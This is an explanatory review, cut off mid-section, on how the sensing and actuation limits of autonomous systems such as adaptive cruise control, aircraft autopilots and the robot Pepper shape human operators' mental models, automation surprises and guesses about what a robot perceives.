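# How limited sensing and actuation shape human operators' understanding of autonomous systems

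## Sensors, actuators and the operator's mental model

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task, such as keeping a car at a steady distance behind another car, without moment-to-moment commands from a person. It takes in information through sensors (cameras, radar, thermometers, satellite receivers) and acts on its surroundings through actuators (brakes, motors, grippers, the control surfaces of an aircraft). Software connects the two. The machine can respond only to changes that its sensors register, and only with actions that its actuators can produce.

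Most autonomous systems still have a person in charge. The operator is whoever directs or supervises the system or may have to take over from it, including pilots, drivers, people who work beside robots and staff who monitor machines remotely. The platform is the physical machine that carries the sensors, actuators and software. Operators rarely know the design in detail, so they rely on a mental model, a set of working beliefs about what the system senses, what it can do and how it will respond. This model can leave out most of the engineering and still be useful, but it serves the operator badly if it is wrong about a limit that matters in the next few seconds.

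### From sensor reading to brake command

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a convenient first example because it controls only a car's speed. Transport Canada's *Adaptive cruise control* outlines how it works. The driver chooses a cruising speed and a following distance, a sensor at the front measures the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, and the system adjusts the car's speed accordingly, with limited braking if necessary.

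Moeckli, Brown and colleagues (2015) built a working model of Toyota's laser-based adaptive cruise control for a driving simulator at the University of Iowa and checked it on the road against a 2010 Toyota Avalon. They published the model's parameters and the order of its computations in *Evaluation of Adaptive Cruise Control Interface Requirements*.

The simulated laser sensor reaches 400 feet ahead and covers an angle of 16 degrees. Thirty times a second, it checks up to 20 of the nearest vehicles and drops any that are out of range or moving slower than 7 mph. It then checks which of the remaining vehicles are inside the cone of the beam, correcting for bends in the road, which it estimates from the car's own speed and rate of turn. A vehicle that passes these tests becomes the lead vehicle after a short lag.

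What happens next depends on the mode, a state of the automation in which it follows one particular set of rules. With no lead vehicle, the system is in free-driving mode and computes an acceleration in proportion to the difference between the set speed and the actual speed. In vehicle-following mode it first works out how far back the car ought to be:

desired distance = time gap × speed

The driver can choose a time gap of 1.24, 2.04 or 3.04 seconds. At 65 mph, the middle setting is about 194 feet. The software compares the desired distance with the measured distance, accounts for how quickly the measured distance is changing, and calculates a desired acceleration or deceleration. It then keeps the result within fixed limits, which for braking is a maximum of 0.3 g, or three-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity. The software uses the throttle to accelerate and the brakes to decelerate.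 If the car needs to brake harder than 0.3 g, an alert sounds and the driver must supply the additional braking.

The driver sees little of this. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) point out in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface* that driver-assistance features show their status mainly through the instrument cluster. In the Avalon, a vehicle icon appears on the dashboard once the laser has picked up a lead vehicle. The driver then feels the car slow down and, in a severe case, hears the alert. The icon confirms that the system has a target, but it does not show where the cone ends or why a vehicle in plain view through the windscreen has produced no icon.

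A system's sensing range is the set of differences in the world, in kind as well as distance, that its sensors and recognition software can register. A stationary car 200 feet ahead is within reach of the Toyota's laser but outside the system's sensing range, because the software discards it. The actuation range is the set of physical effects the system can produce, including limits on force, speed and reach. ACC can speed a car up and slow it down, but it cannot steer around an obstacle. Control authority is how far, and through which controls, the automation is able or permitted to act. The 0.3 g ceiling is a limit on control authority, since the same brakes will slow the car much harder when the driver presses the pedal. Clemson University's *Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* gives almost the same figure, 3 metres per second squared, as the maximum deceleration in many systems.

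These limits interact. A car that brakes at 0.3 g from 65 mph needs about 470 feet to stop, but the laser reaches only 400. Removing the 7 mph threshold alone would therefore not have made the system safe against a stationary queue at that speed.

The 2010 Toyota is an old design. Current systems commonly use radar, cameras or both, and the product name does not reveal which, according to *Adaptive Cruise Control*, a technical reference page last modified in July 2026. The draft of the revised international standard, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, distinguishes full-speed-range systems from limited-speed-range ones, and the more advanced systems can follow a vehicle down to a standstill. Transport Canada still cautions, however, that ACC may not respond to stopped vehicles. A driver who changes cars may therefore find that a system with the same name has a different sensing range.

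### Why supervision requires prediction

Suppose a car controlled by the Toyota system is travelling at 65 mph when it comes within 400 feet of a stationary truck. It will hit the truck in a little over four seconds. A driver who waits to see whether the car will slow down loses part of that time, and in this case the car does nothing. To intervene in time, the driver has to judge beforehand whether the system will cope. That judgement requires beliefs about what the system registers (does it respond to stationary vehicles?) and what it can do (would it brake hard enough?).

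In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) make the same general point that drivers need to understand ACC's sensor and braking limits so they can step in when a situation exceeds them. They add that the road gives few noticeable cues that ACC is failing. The distance to the car ahead often shrinks gradually, and the first changes may be too small to perceive.

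They also distinguish two ways in which ACC can fall short. In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead may brake harder than the system can match, but the driver can see it braking. In rain, water may weaken the radar signal so that the system loses track of a vehicle that is behaving normally. That vehicle's behavior doesn't reveal the problem, and rain is only a probabilistic sign of it. A driver who does not know that rain can affect the sensor has little reason to suspect a failure.

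Regular use of a system does not guarantee that drivers understand it. Of the 24 ACC owners in the study by Moeckli and colleagues, 18 thought that their system would slow or stop the car for a stopped vehicle in the road. Only two understood that it did not detect stopped vehicles. The sample was small and limited to Iowa drivers with Toyota and Lexus cars. The participants also made few critical errors in the simulator, and none of those errors ended in a collision. A driver who keeps watching the road can make up for a good deal of misunderstanding, but has less room for error when trusting the system to handle something it cannot detect.

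*The ironies of human factors* (2025) revisits a 1983 paper in which the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that supervising automation is itself skilled work. People without the relevant skill cannot monitor automation properly, she argued, because they would not know what to look for, and they would be of no use if they had to take over. Everyday language about automation tends to suggest the opposite. The National Academies' guide for driver educators, *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025), lists "set and forget" among the phrases that describe adaptive cruise control (ACC) inaccurately.

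### Automation surprise

An automation surprise occurs when automation acts, or fails to act, contrary to the operator's expectation. Much of the research on it concerns airline pilots. Wiener's *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989) reported on a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The crews were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about automation's effect on workload and errors. Later researchers credit Wiener with collecting the questions pilots ask when the automation puzzles them. *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, words them as three questions: what is it doing now, what is it going to do next, and why is it doing that?

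Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe how an automation surprise unfolds. It starts with a mismatch between what the crew believes the automation will do and what it is set up to do. A pilot may have made an entry that would have been right in a different mode, or the automation may have changed mode without a direct command, in response to earlier inputs, its internal logic and the conditions its sensors register. The crew generally does not notice the mismatch from the displays. They discover it when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then they may have little time to recover.

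ACC can produce a small version of the same sequence. On a tight bend, the lead vehicle may leave the 16-degree cone. The system then returns to free-driving mode and, if the car is below its set speed, accelerates. The driver can still see the other vehicle and finds the car speeding up towards it. Participants in the study by Moeckli and colleagues complained about this acceleration.

According to Woods and Sarter, surprise is most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's mental model has gaps, and feedback about present and future behaviour is weak. The mental model is therefore one contributor among several, which bears on a dispute that Dekker (2019) outlines in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*. One school measures the individual operator's thinking against a norm. Another treats understanding as something people and equipment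 produce together, so a wrong belief may indicate a fault in the display or the training as much as in the pilot. The second view fits the driver on the bend better, because that driver's reasoning was not careless.

Researchers have not always agreed about how serious automation surprises are. Sherry and colleagues wrote that nobody had cited automation surprise as the contributing factor in an accident, and stressed its effect on workload instead. Woods and Sarter pointed to accidents in which the misunderstanding lasted too long for the crew to recover, though they found that most breakdowns have no significant consequences. *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, a later study by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, also links surprises to a number of fatal airline accidents. It seems that surprises are common and usually harmless, but that a few have contributed to disasters.

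Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, described the problem in more general terms that apply to everyday devices. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person wants and the physical actions a device accepts, and the gulf of evaluation is the gap between the device's physical state and the person's ability to interpret it in terms of those wants. Norman's refrigerator had one control marked "freezer" and one marked "fresh food", but Norman suspected that it had only one thermostat, in one of the two compartments. Norman didn't know which temperature the thermostat sensed and had to wait 24 hours after each adjustment, so he could hardly work out how to set the controls.

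### Inputs, decision rules and attention

The refrigerator owner's main difficulty is not knowing the inputs. The rule is simple (cool when the thermostat reads too warm), but the owner does not know which temperature the thermostat measures. A hidden input is a signal that affects a system's behaviour without the operator's knowledge. Operators can also make the reverse error and think the system has an input that it lacks, as the ACC owners did with stopped vehicles.

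An operator may know every signal that the system uses but not the decision rule that combines them. It is also possible to know the rule without knowing what the system can sense. A driver could memorize the formula for following distance, for example, and still expect the car to brake for a stationary truck. Another driver might know nothing about the formula but be well prepared, having learned that the car does not register stationary vehicles.

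In aviation, pilots have misunderstood both the inputs that automation uses and the rules it applies to them. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which some pilots wrongly assumed that all vertical navigation modes, which manage climb and descent, take their target altitude from the programmed flight plan. In the autopilot that Sherry and colleagues modelled, this input could come from a window on the control panel or from the aircraft's current altitude, and some modes had no altitude target. One scenario that Mauro and colleagues put to pilots involves a mistake about a rule. As the aircraft nears its assigned altitude, the automation enters a capture mode, in which it does not respond to a newly entered altitude. The pilot knows the input, having just typed it in, but does not know that the rule for using it has changed.

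Mauro and colleagues argue that pilots do not need to know the underlying engineering, only what the automation controls in each mode, which data about the aircraft it uses, what its targets are, and what it will do when it reaches or misses them. The second item concerns the automation's inputs and the last concerns its rules, but the two often overlap in practice. The Toyota's 7 mph threshold is a rule in the software, but for the driver it works as a limit on sensing, because the effect is the same as if the system could not detect a vehicle below the threshold.

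Operators also miss information through inattention, but paying closer attention does not correct a wrong belief. The same Boeing research found that pilots missed 30–40 percent of changes in the mode display, even though a green box appears briefly around each change. Pilots presumably missed some of these because they were looking elsewhere. However, the autopilot display that Sherry and colleagues studied could show identical text for a climb that would level off at the assigned altitude and for one that would carry the aircraft away from it, so even a pilot who read that text closely could not use it to tell the two apart. Beliefs also affect what operators look for. Woods and Sarter note that useful feedback depends partly on the user knowing when to look for what. A driver who does not know that rain can weaken a radar signal will not think to check for it.

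The questions are how limited sensing and actuation constrain what an autonomous system does, how operators form wrong beliefs about those limits, what results from those beliefs, and which remedies help. Opaque decision rules and wandering attention are relevant where they make a wrong belief about the system's inputs or capabilities harder to detect.

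## How sensing and actuation limit what a system can do

Toyota's laser-based cruise control responds to a stationary truck the same way it responds to an empty road, because its software identifies no lead vehicle in either case. Roboticists describe such limits with a little mathematics, which can also be used to define precisely what it means for an operator to be wrong about what a system senses.

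### Same readings, same response

Let x stand for the state of the world, meaning everything about the platform and its surroundings that could matter, such as positions, speeds and weather. The sensors turn this state into an observation, o:

o = h(x)

A sensor nearly always gives the same observation for many different states. *Virtual Reality for Robots* (2019) describes a proximity sensor that returns TRUE within five centimetres of a wall and FALSE otherwise. It returns TRUE whether the wall is brick or glass, and whether it is one centimetre away or four. In *Sensors*, a section of the textbook *Planning Algorithms*, LaValle calls the set of states that could have produced a reading the reading's preimage. The extreme case is the null sensor, which always reads zero and so provides no information about the state.

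A system can also use earlier readings. In general it follows a policy, π, which chooses each action from the history of observations so far:

aₜ = π(o₀, o₁, …, oₜ)

Suppose the same system, with the same memory, starts in two situations that look different to a person. If the first observation is the same in both, the policy has the same input and must choose the same action. That action changes the world, and the sensors take a new reading. If the new readings also match, the histories match, so the next action is the same too. The system therefore behaves identically in the two situations until some reading differs, whether the policy is ten lines of code or a large neural network.

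This changes only slightly when a policy chooses at random or a noisy sensor gives different readings of the same state. *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (2024) models noise by replacing h with a probability distribution over readings for each state. If two situations produce the same distribution of readings under the same actions, the system's responses will also have the same distribution, although individual runs may differ by chance.

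Weinstein and LaValle (2024), in *Equivalent Environments and Covering Spaces for Robots*, call two environments indistinguishable if every possible sequence of motor commands produces identical readings in both. In one of their examples, a robot on a circular track cannot rule out, whatever sensor it carries, that it is on an endless straight line with repeating scenery. In practice, a robot with simple sensors that circles an obstacle may keep adding "new" regions to its map indefinitely. It can solve this problem if it can drop pebbles and recognize them later, so an extra actuator sometimes makes up for a weak sensor. The definition is stricter than necessary for predicting one particular system, because the readings only have to match along the actions that system actually takes.

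The mapping h includes recognition software, so h(x) = r(s(x)), where s is the raw sensor and r is the recognition step. Because recognition works only on the sensor's output, it can merge situations that differ in the raw data, but it cannot separate situations whose raw data are identical. Weinstein and LaValle model such processing as a filter that groups observations. The Toyota's 7 mph threshold is one such filter. A software update can therefore change a system's sensing range, within the limits of the hardware, without changing how the car looks.

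### Two errors about what the system senses

An operator's mental model includes an assumed observation function, h′. Few operators could write it down, but their expectations about what the system will detect reflect it.

Sometimes the operator sees a difference that the system does not register. In symbols, h′(x₁) ≠ h′(x₂) but h(x₁) = h(x₂). The operator may then wrongly assume that the system registers it too. Most of the cruise control owners whom Moeckli and colleagues questioned made this error about stopped vehicles. The error can be lethal with the automatic guns that defend warships against incoming threats. Schraagen explains in *Bounded Autonomy* that these guns engage whatever matches a preset profile, based for instance on speed and angle of approach. They will also destroy a friendly target that fits the profile.

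The reverse error occurs when the system registers a difference that the operator does not see, so that h′(x₁) = h′(x₂) but h(x₁) ≠ h(x₂). The signal that distinguishes the two states is a hidden input. The Toyota estimates the curve of the road partly from the car's rate of turn, so a small steering correction could change which vehicles the software places inside the beam. To a driver who does not know this, the car would seem to behave differently in identical conditions.

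An operator who expects too much of the sensors tends to wait for a response that never comes. A hidden input more often leads to an action with no apparent cause. Both errors can go unnoticed for years. A false belief about stopped vehicles has no effect until a stopped vehicle is in the lane, and a hidden input has no effect while the policy produces the same action for both readings. Long, uneventful use is therefore weak evidence that an operator's h′ is right.

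### Perceptual aliasing and memory

An ambiguous sensor reading does no harm if the same action suits every state that could have produced it. For example, a robot that must stop short of walls doesn't need to tell brick from glass. The difficult case is perceptual aliasing, which *Perseus* (2011) defines as different parts of the environment appearing similar to the sensors but requiring different actions. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) traces the problem to a 1991 paper by Whitehead and Ballard.

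Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* uses an agent trying to get from an office to a printer to show how limited sensing restricts what a system can do. After leaving the office, the agent may end up in either of two places that both look like "hall" but require different moves. If it has no memory and always makes the same move in a hall, it takes an infinite number of steps on average. Choosing at random would be better, because the agent would sometimes go the right way.

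Memory is the usual remedy. An agent that remembers its route may be able to tell the two halls apart. It still responds identically to identical histories, but its behaviour becomes harder for an operator to follow. When two moments look the same to the operator and produce the same current reading, the agent can still respond differently because of a sensor reading from a minute earlier, which the operator may not know about.

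A stored reading also does not guarantee that the system will use it well. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) tested whether AI models could identify handwritten digits from a series of partial glimpses. The models were significantly less accurate than when they saw the whole image, even when they could look back at every earlier glimpse. The form of the memory also affected the results. Without access to past images, Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 54% using written notes and 57% using a grid map, while other models responded differently to the change. No model exceeded 30% on sequences of several digits. An operator who knows that a camera has covered the whole scene therefore cannot conclude that the system has combined the views into a whole.

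### How sensors cap performance

Sensors also limit how well any policy can do. The dispute over whether self-driving cars can rely on cameras alone motivated *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022). The paper derives an upper bound on a robot's expected reward that holds for every policy, however much computing power it uses. For a single decision, the bound depends on how well the robot could do without a sensor and how much information the sensor provides about the state.

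Suppose a drone must pass an obstacle through a gap that is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Without a sensor, it succeeds half the time. If its sensor supplies only 0.2 bits of the one bit needed to identify the correct side, it can succeed at most about 76% of the time, however good its software is. If the gap were always on the left, the drone could succeed every time without a sensor, so whether a sensor is adequate depends on the task.

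*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) tightened this kind of bound for tasks with many steps. Earlier calculations overestimated how much information the sensor could supply because they assessed it on an uncontrolled system. A good controller keeps the system close to where it should be, which leaves less for the sensor to reveal. On a simple problem with a known best solution, the new bound reached over 80% of the lowest achievable cost at moderate sensor noise. Both papers demonstrate their methods on small problems, such as catching a falling object or steering a simplified car, so the dispute about cameras remains open.

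### Saturation and the reachable set

Once an actuator saturates, or reaches its limit, a larger command no longer produces a larger effect. With the Toyota's 0.3 g limit, the driver feels the same deceleration whether the situation requires 0.3 g or 0.6 g.

Designers can also build saturation into the control rule. In *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026), a robot adjusts its normal speed according to the strength of an internal decision variable, z:

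commanded speed = normal speed × (1 + κ tanh(cz))

Here κ and c are constants, and the tanh function stays between −1 and 1. If κ is 0.5, the commanded speed stays between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal, so the robot never receives a command to stop, however strong the decision. According to the paper, actuator lag also limits how quickly the speed can change.

A platform's reachable set contains all the states it can get to from its present state within a given time. Suppose a car is moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its automation can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s² but cannot steer. After two seconds the car will be between 34 and 46 metres further along the road. The automation cannot prevent it from hitting a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead. Braking at 8 m/s², which is possible with good brakes on a dry road, would stop the car in 25 metres.

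The reachable set depends on what the platform is already doing. *LACART* (2026) points out that a car cannot rotate in place. At its maximum steering angle, a car turns more slowly as its forward speed drops, and it cannot turn at all at a standstill. Accidents can happen when the automation commands a movement outside the reachable set, or when the operator relies on one.

### Stopping within sensor range

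The limits on sensing and actuation combine in a simple condition for a car that approaches a stationary obstacle. Let v be its speed, t the delay before the brakes act, a the deceleration and R the distance at which the sensors detect the obstacle. The car covers v·t during the delay. It then needs v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). It can stop in time only if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ R

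Solving for the highest speed that meets the condition gives

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2aR)

With an assumed delay of half a second, the results are as follows.

| Sensor range R | Deceleration a | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 3 m/s² | about 83 km/h |
| 100 m | 8 m/s² | about 130 km/h |
| 50 m | 3 m/s² | about 57 km/h |
| 50 m | 8 m/s² | about 88 km/h |

A driver needs to know both the sensor range and the strength of the brakes to work out the safe speed. Doubling the range less than doubles the safe speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. For the Toyota without its 7 mph threshold, the formula gives about 91 km/h (57 mph).

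*Perception Simplex* (2022) uses the same condition with no delay and a deceleration of 7.5 m/s². At a range of 100 metres, this allows a speed of 139 km/h, or 127 km/h with half a second of delay. Proofs of robot safety tend to be more cautious. *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X (System Description)* (2022) assumes that the robot accelerates as hard as it can for the whole reaction time before it brakes. The robot may steer or accelerate only if it could still stop before hitting any visible obstacle and before leaving the area visible when it made the decision. Otherwise it must make an emergency stop. Moving obstacles reduce the safe speed further, and *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) notes that it can fall to zero if the obstacles move too fast or the robot's brakes are too weak.

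A different rule applies to platforms that swerve. For small drones, *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) derives a maximum closing speed that is directly proportional to detection range. In its comparison, cutting sensor delay from 26 to 7 milliseconds raised the permissible speed only from 3.38 to 3.49 m/s. Radar's main advantage was that it kept its range in poor visibility. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) also accounts for the time a quadrotor needs to rotate before it can dodge, which earlier calculations left out.

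Regulators set speed limits for automation too. According to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the original UN regulation on automated lane keeping allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a later version allows up to 130 km/h. When the UN working party discussed the increase, it also discussed how a car should adapt its speed if its braking performance (a in the formula) or detection range (R) deteriorates, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Such a speed limit is part of a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work.

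### Bounded behaviour can still be unpredictable

An operator who knows a system's limits can rule out many actions but may not know which of the remaining ones it will take. The Toyota will not brake harder than 0.3 g, but a driver who knows this may still be unsure whether it will slow down for a motorcycle near the edge of the beam. Knowing the limit is enough when an obstacle is so close that the automation could not stop in time, because the driver then has to act whatever the automation does.

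Schraagen proposes the term bounded autonomy, by analogy with the economist Herbert Simon's bounded rationality. Simon argued that people cope with complex problems by reasoning about simplified models of them. Schraagen argues that machines likewise act autonomously only with regard to a simplified model of their surroundings, and that they can adapt to only a small part of the real world's variety. What a weapon platform can do on its own depends on target parameters people set beforehand and on legal, ethical and societal constraints. Schraagen concludes that bounded autonomy makes meaningful human control possible.

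That seems right, but people who set a system's bounds may not know everything that falls within them. The naval gun that fires on a friendly aircraft, for example, is operating within its parameters. Schraagen is more doubtful about weapons that could change their own rules through learning, which commanders would probably reject as unpredictable in practice.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) distinguish mathematically between bounded and predictable systems. They call an AI system weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. They assume that the system picks the decision it expects to score best, and that it correctly understands the effects of its actions in the environment where people have observed it.

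Even then, prediction can fail. In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two internal models fit all the observations equally well. Suppose the patients then take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Under one model, the average scores for the two treatments are 0.2 and 0.8, so the AI prefers the second. Under the other, they are 0.8 and 0.4, so it prefers the first. An observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned, so they cannot rule out either choice. Prediction is easier when the new condition was already common in the earlier data.

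When a system has learned components, its engineers may not know its internal model either. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that an AI agent's world model comes from training, not from an engineer. For a certain class of agents, however, testers can reconstruct the model from behaviour by altering the environment or hiding some of the agent's observations. An operator who has only watched a system in ordinary conditions lacks that evidence.

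### Inferring a limited view from movement

If an agent's actions depend on what it observes, its movements should contain clues about its field of view. *Understanding and Imitating Human-Robot Motion with Restricted Visual Fields* (Bhatt, Zhen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent's view by its range, its angle and the probability that the agent notices an obstacle within view. It models these separately from the policy that controls where the agent moves and looks.

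In simulations with 500 paths per scenario, the researchers estimated the agent's view fairly accurately. For example, they estimated a true range of 55 units as 57 and a detection probability of 0.8 as 0.83. On average, the paths they predicted from these estimates were close to the real ones, though the errors varied widely. The task was easier than it would be in practice because the researchers already knew the agent's movement policy.

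They then recorded eight people steering a robot through moving obstacles in a computer game that showed only a cone-shaped part of the scene. The participants spent 1.46% of their time dangerously close to an obstacle. A model that had learned both how they moved and where they looked spent 4.64%, and a version that turned its view at a constant rate spent 9.06%. Learning where people look therefore brought the model closer to human behaviour, though a considerable gap remained. This comparison also tested imitation, so it is only indirect evidence that modelling a limited view improves prediction.

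*In View or Out of View?* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for robots to estimate a person's unknown field of view during a task. After each of the person's actions, the robot gives more weight to the fields of view that would make that action likely. It can then adjust its behaviour to stay in or out of sight. The researchers tested this method with three robot policies in a simulated kitchen. The policy that improved most had tried to infer its partner's current task while assuming that the partner could see everything. With the method added, its average rose from 0.69 to 1.06 dishes per session. Before that, it had done worse than a policy that ignored its partner, which delivered 1.16. The false assumption doesn't explain the whole gap, because the policy also lagged when the partner could see in all directions.

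Twelve people then played the same game with a restricted view. They completed an average of 11.75 subtasks with a robot that stayed in sight and 3.17 with the unmodified one. The game's design contributed to this result, because players could look for an item only after seeing the robot carry it. In a driving game, participants had slightly fewer collisions when other cars kept out of view (1.17 per session, compared with 1.25).

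Fu and colleagues also found that a robot has to infer a person's view and task together, or it may attribute an action to the wrong cause. Operators face the same difficulty with machines. If a car fails to slow down for a truck, the driver may be unable to tell whether its sensors missed the truck or its software detected the truck and determined that braking was unnecessary.

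## How people guess what a robot can perceive

People who share a space with robots often have to guess what the robots have detected. Someone about to cross a robot's path needs to judge whether it has detected them, and someone who asks it for "the cup" needs to judge whether it has detected the cup. A perceptual belief is what an observer thinks a system has detected about its surroundings through its sensors. The word "belief" does not imply that the robot has a mind.

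### The perceptual belief problem

People usually find it easy to judge what another person has perceived, because they can imagine what they would see and hear in the same position. With a robot, they first have to work out which senses it has. Thellman and Ziemke argue in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* that people need to attribute perceptual beliefs to a robot reliably to make sense of it, but that many people who interact with robots do not understand how robots perceive. In the notation of the previous section, an observer can reasonably use their own h as the h′ for another person, but has no ready-made h′ for a robot.

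People read a robot's appearance quickly and largely automatically, and infer its abilities from it, according to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that exposure to fictional robots raises expectations of real ones. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) cites research in which particular features, such as a face, led people to credit robots with particular mental capacities.

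People may also infer a robot's senses from its limbs. *Bot Appétit!* (2025) proposes that people tend to assume a robot with a hand can feel and a robot with an arm can see where to swing it. This hypothesis comes from an exploratory study with motionless robots in virtual reality, and nobody has confirmed it yet.

Such clues are unreliable because the sensor that matters may be somewhere else, such as a laser scanner in the base, and because two identical bodies can run different recognition software. The humanoid robot Pepper has two large eyes, but its horizontal field of view is only 54.4 degrees, compared with more than 180 for a person, according to Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026) in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*. Without any aid, participants in their study were right 66% of the time when judging whether Pepper could see particular objects on a table.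 Drivers face the same difficulty and form their own theories about what their cars can detect.

### A robot behind a curtain

In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) tested how people guess what a robot can perceive, using four experiments with 155 participants. They adapted a task that psychologists had used with two-year-olds. Participants watched a video of the robot Pepper facing two containers, one of which held a ball. A curtain then closed in front of Pepper, and an experimenter moved the ball from the left container to the right one. Someone asked Pepper where the ball was, and it answered by pointing with one arm.

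The researchers inferred what participants thought Pepper could see from their eye movements, rather than by asking them. An eye tracker recorded whether participants glanced at one of Pepper's arms before it moved. A glance at the left arm implied that the participant expected Pepper to point to the ball's old location, and so assumed Pepper did not know the ball had been moved. A glance at the right arm implied that the participant assumed Pepper did know. In a practice trial with no curtain in the way, 20 of the 22 participants who glanced at an arm chose the correct one, so the glances seemed to reflect what people expected.

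The first experiment compared a blackout curtain with a transparent shower curtain. The second used the blackout curtain with containers that made distinctive sounds when the experimenter opened them, closed them or dropped the ball in. Each condition had 30 participants.

| Curtain | Sound of the move | Participants with a usable glance | Assumed Pepper knew about the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | Silent | 13 | 2 |
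| Transparent | Silent | 10 | 6 |
| Opaque | Audible | 8 | 8 |

With the silent opaque curtain, 11 of 13 participants therefore assumed that Pepper could not see through it. With the transparent curtain, 4 of 10 assumed that it could not see through, which is close to chance. All eight who gave a usable glance in the audible condition expected Pepper to know where the ball had gone. (Thellman and Ziemke wrote that these eight looked at the left arm, apparently by mistake, since in their design this would mean that Pepper had not heard the move.)

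In the audible condition, Pepper would need more than a microphone. It would have to register the sounds, connect each one with a container it had seen earlier, and realize that this was relevant to the question about the ball.

### Do people assume human-like senses?

Thellman and Ziemke conclude that most participants relied on anthropocentric assumptions, expecting the robot's senses to resemble their own. The audible condition is the best evidence for this. When the move was silent, the blackout curtain led most people to expect the old location, so the sounds presumably changed their minds. But the sounds may simply have drawn the participants' own attention to the container on the right.

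The silent opaque condition provides less support than it seems to, because a blackout curtain blocks ordinary cameras as well as human eyes. Participants would have made the same prediction whether they thought of Pepper as a mobile camera or as a person.

The transparent curtain is the better test, because a person could easily see through it. If people assumed human-like sight by default, nearly all of the ten should have expected Pepper to know about the move, but only six did. Some participants may have doubted that a camera could see through the plastic. Others may have assumed that the curtain blocked Pepper's view, because otherwise there would be no reason to draw it.

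But ten glances are too few to support a firm conclusion. Six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Expectations matched human sight for 11 of 13 participants with the opaque curtain and 6 of 10 with the transparent one, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.34, Fisher's exact test). Thellman and Ziemke acknowledge that the transparent condition may have lacked statistical power, and calculate that they would have needed at least 30 usable glances to detect a small or medium effect. The result therefore does not refute the idea of a human-like default, but it means the evidence for one comes mainly from eight people's glances in the audible condition.

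Participants who glanced may also differ from those who did not. On average, only 38% of participants produced a usable glance across the test trials, and the figure fell as low as 27%. People who had no idea what Pepper would do had little reason to look at either arm in advance, so the counts may describe people with fairly firm expectations and understate how many were unsure.

Pepper had no working vision in the videos, and the researchers decided in advance where it would point. The experiments could still show what people assume, but they could not measure how well people predict a robot with real sensors. The participants were young, averaging about 25 years old, and saw only videos of one kind of robot.

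Thellman and Ziemke expect the findings to hold more widely, because research on how people infer beliefs has found that it makes little difference whether the character is a puppet, a drawing or a real person. This argument is not entirely convincing, because people normally assume that a puppet in a story sees and hears as a person does. Studies with puppets are therefore weak evidence of how people judge a machine when they are unsure what it can sense.

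*Human-like interactions prompt people to take a robot’s perspective* reports that earlier studies suggest people engage in visual perspective taking, or working out what someone else can see, more readily with agents that look or move like humans. In *Level-1-visual perspective taking for human and robot avatars*, though, a machine-like robot's viewpoint interfered with people's own judgments, which differed from the result of an earlier study with younger Chinese students.

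Such effects don't clearly show what people believe about a robot's sensors, because people may respond to the direction of a head or an eye without thinking about what the robot can see. *Can the robot “see” what I see?* reviews experiments in which something blocked the line of sight between a gaze and its target. The obstruction reduced or eliminated gaze following in some experiments but made no difference in others.

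Some people go further and credit a robot with understanding what others are thinking. Thellman and de Graaf (2023), in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, describe an online experiment, also with 155 participants, in which a person moved a ball from one cup to another while Pepper was looking away. Nineteen percent explained Pepper's behaviour by saying that it knew the person was deceiving it, and this group was also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later resource-division task. Most participants did not give this explanation, so the assumption that a robot has human-like abilities evidently varies a good deal between people and between abilities.

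People seem to start by assuming that a robot perceives what they would, particularly for hearing in the curtain experiments. The evidence does not show that they assume this for every sense or with much confidence.

### Learning from demonstrations and descriptions

A wrong first guess would matter less if people corrected it quickly. In their third experiment, Thellman and Ziemke showed participants from the opaque and transparent conditions more videos of Pepper. They scripted the robot to do the opposite of what human eyesight would allow, so it always located the ball from behind the opaque curtain and never detected the ball's move from behind the transparent one.

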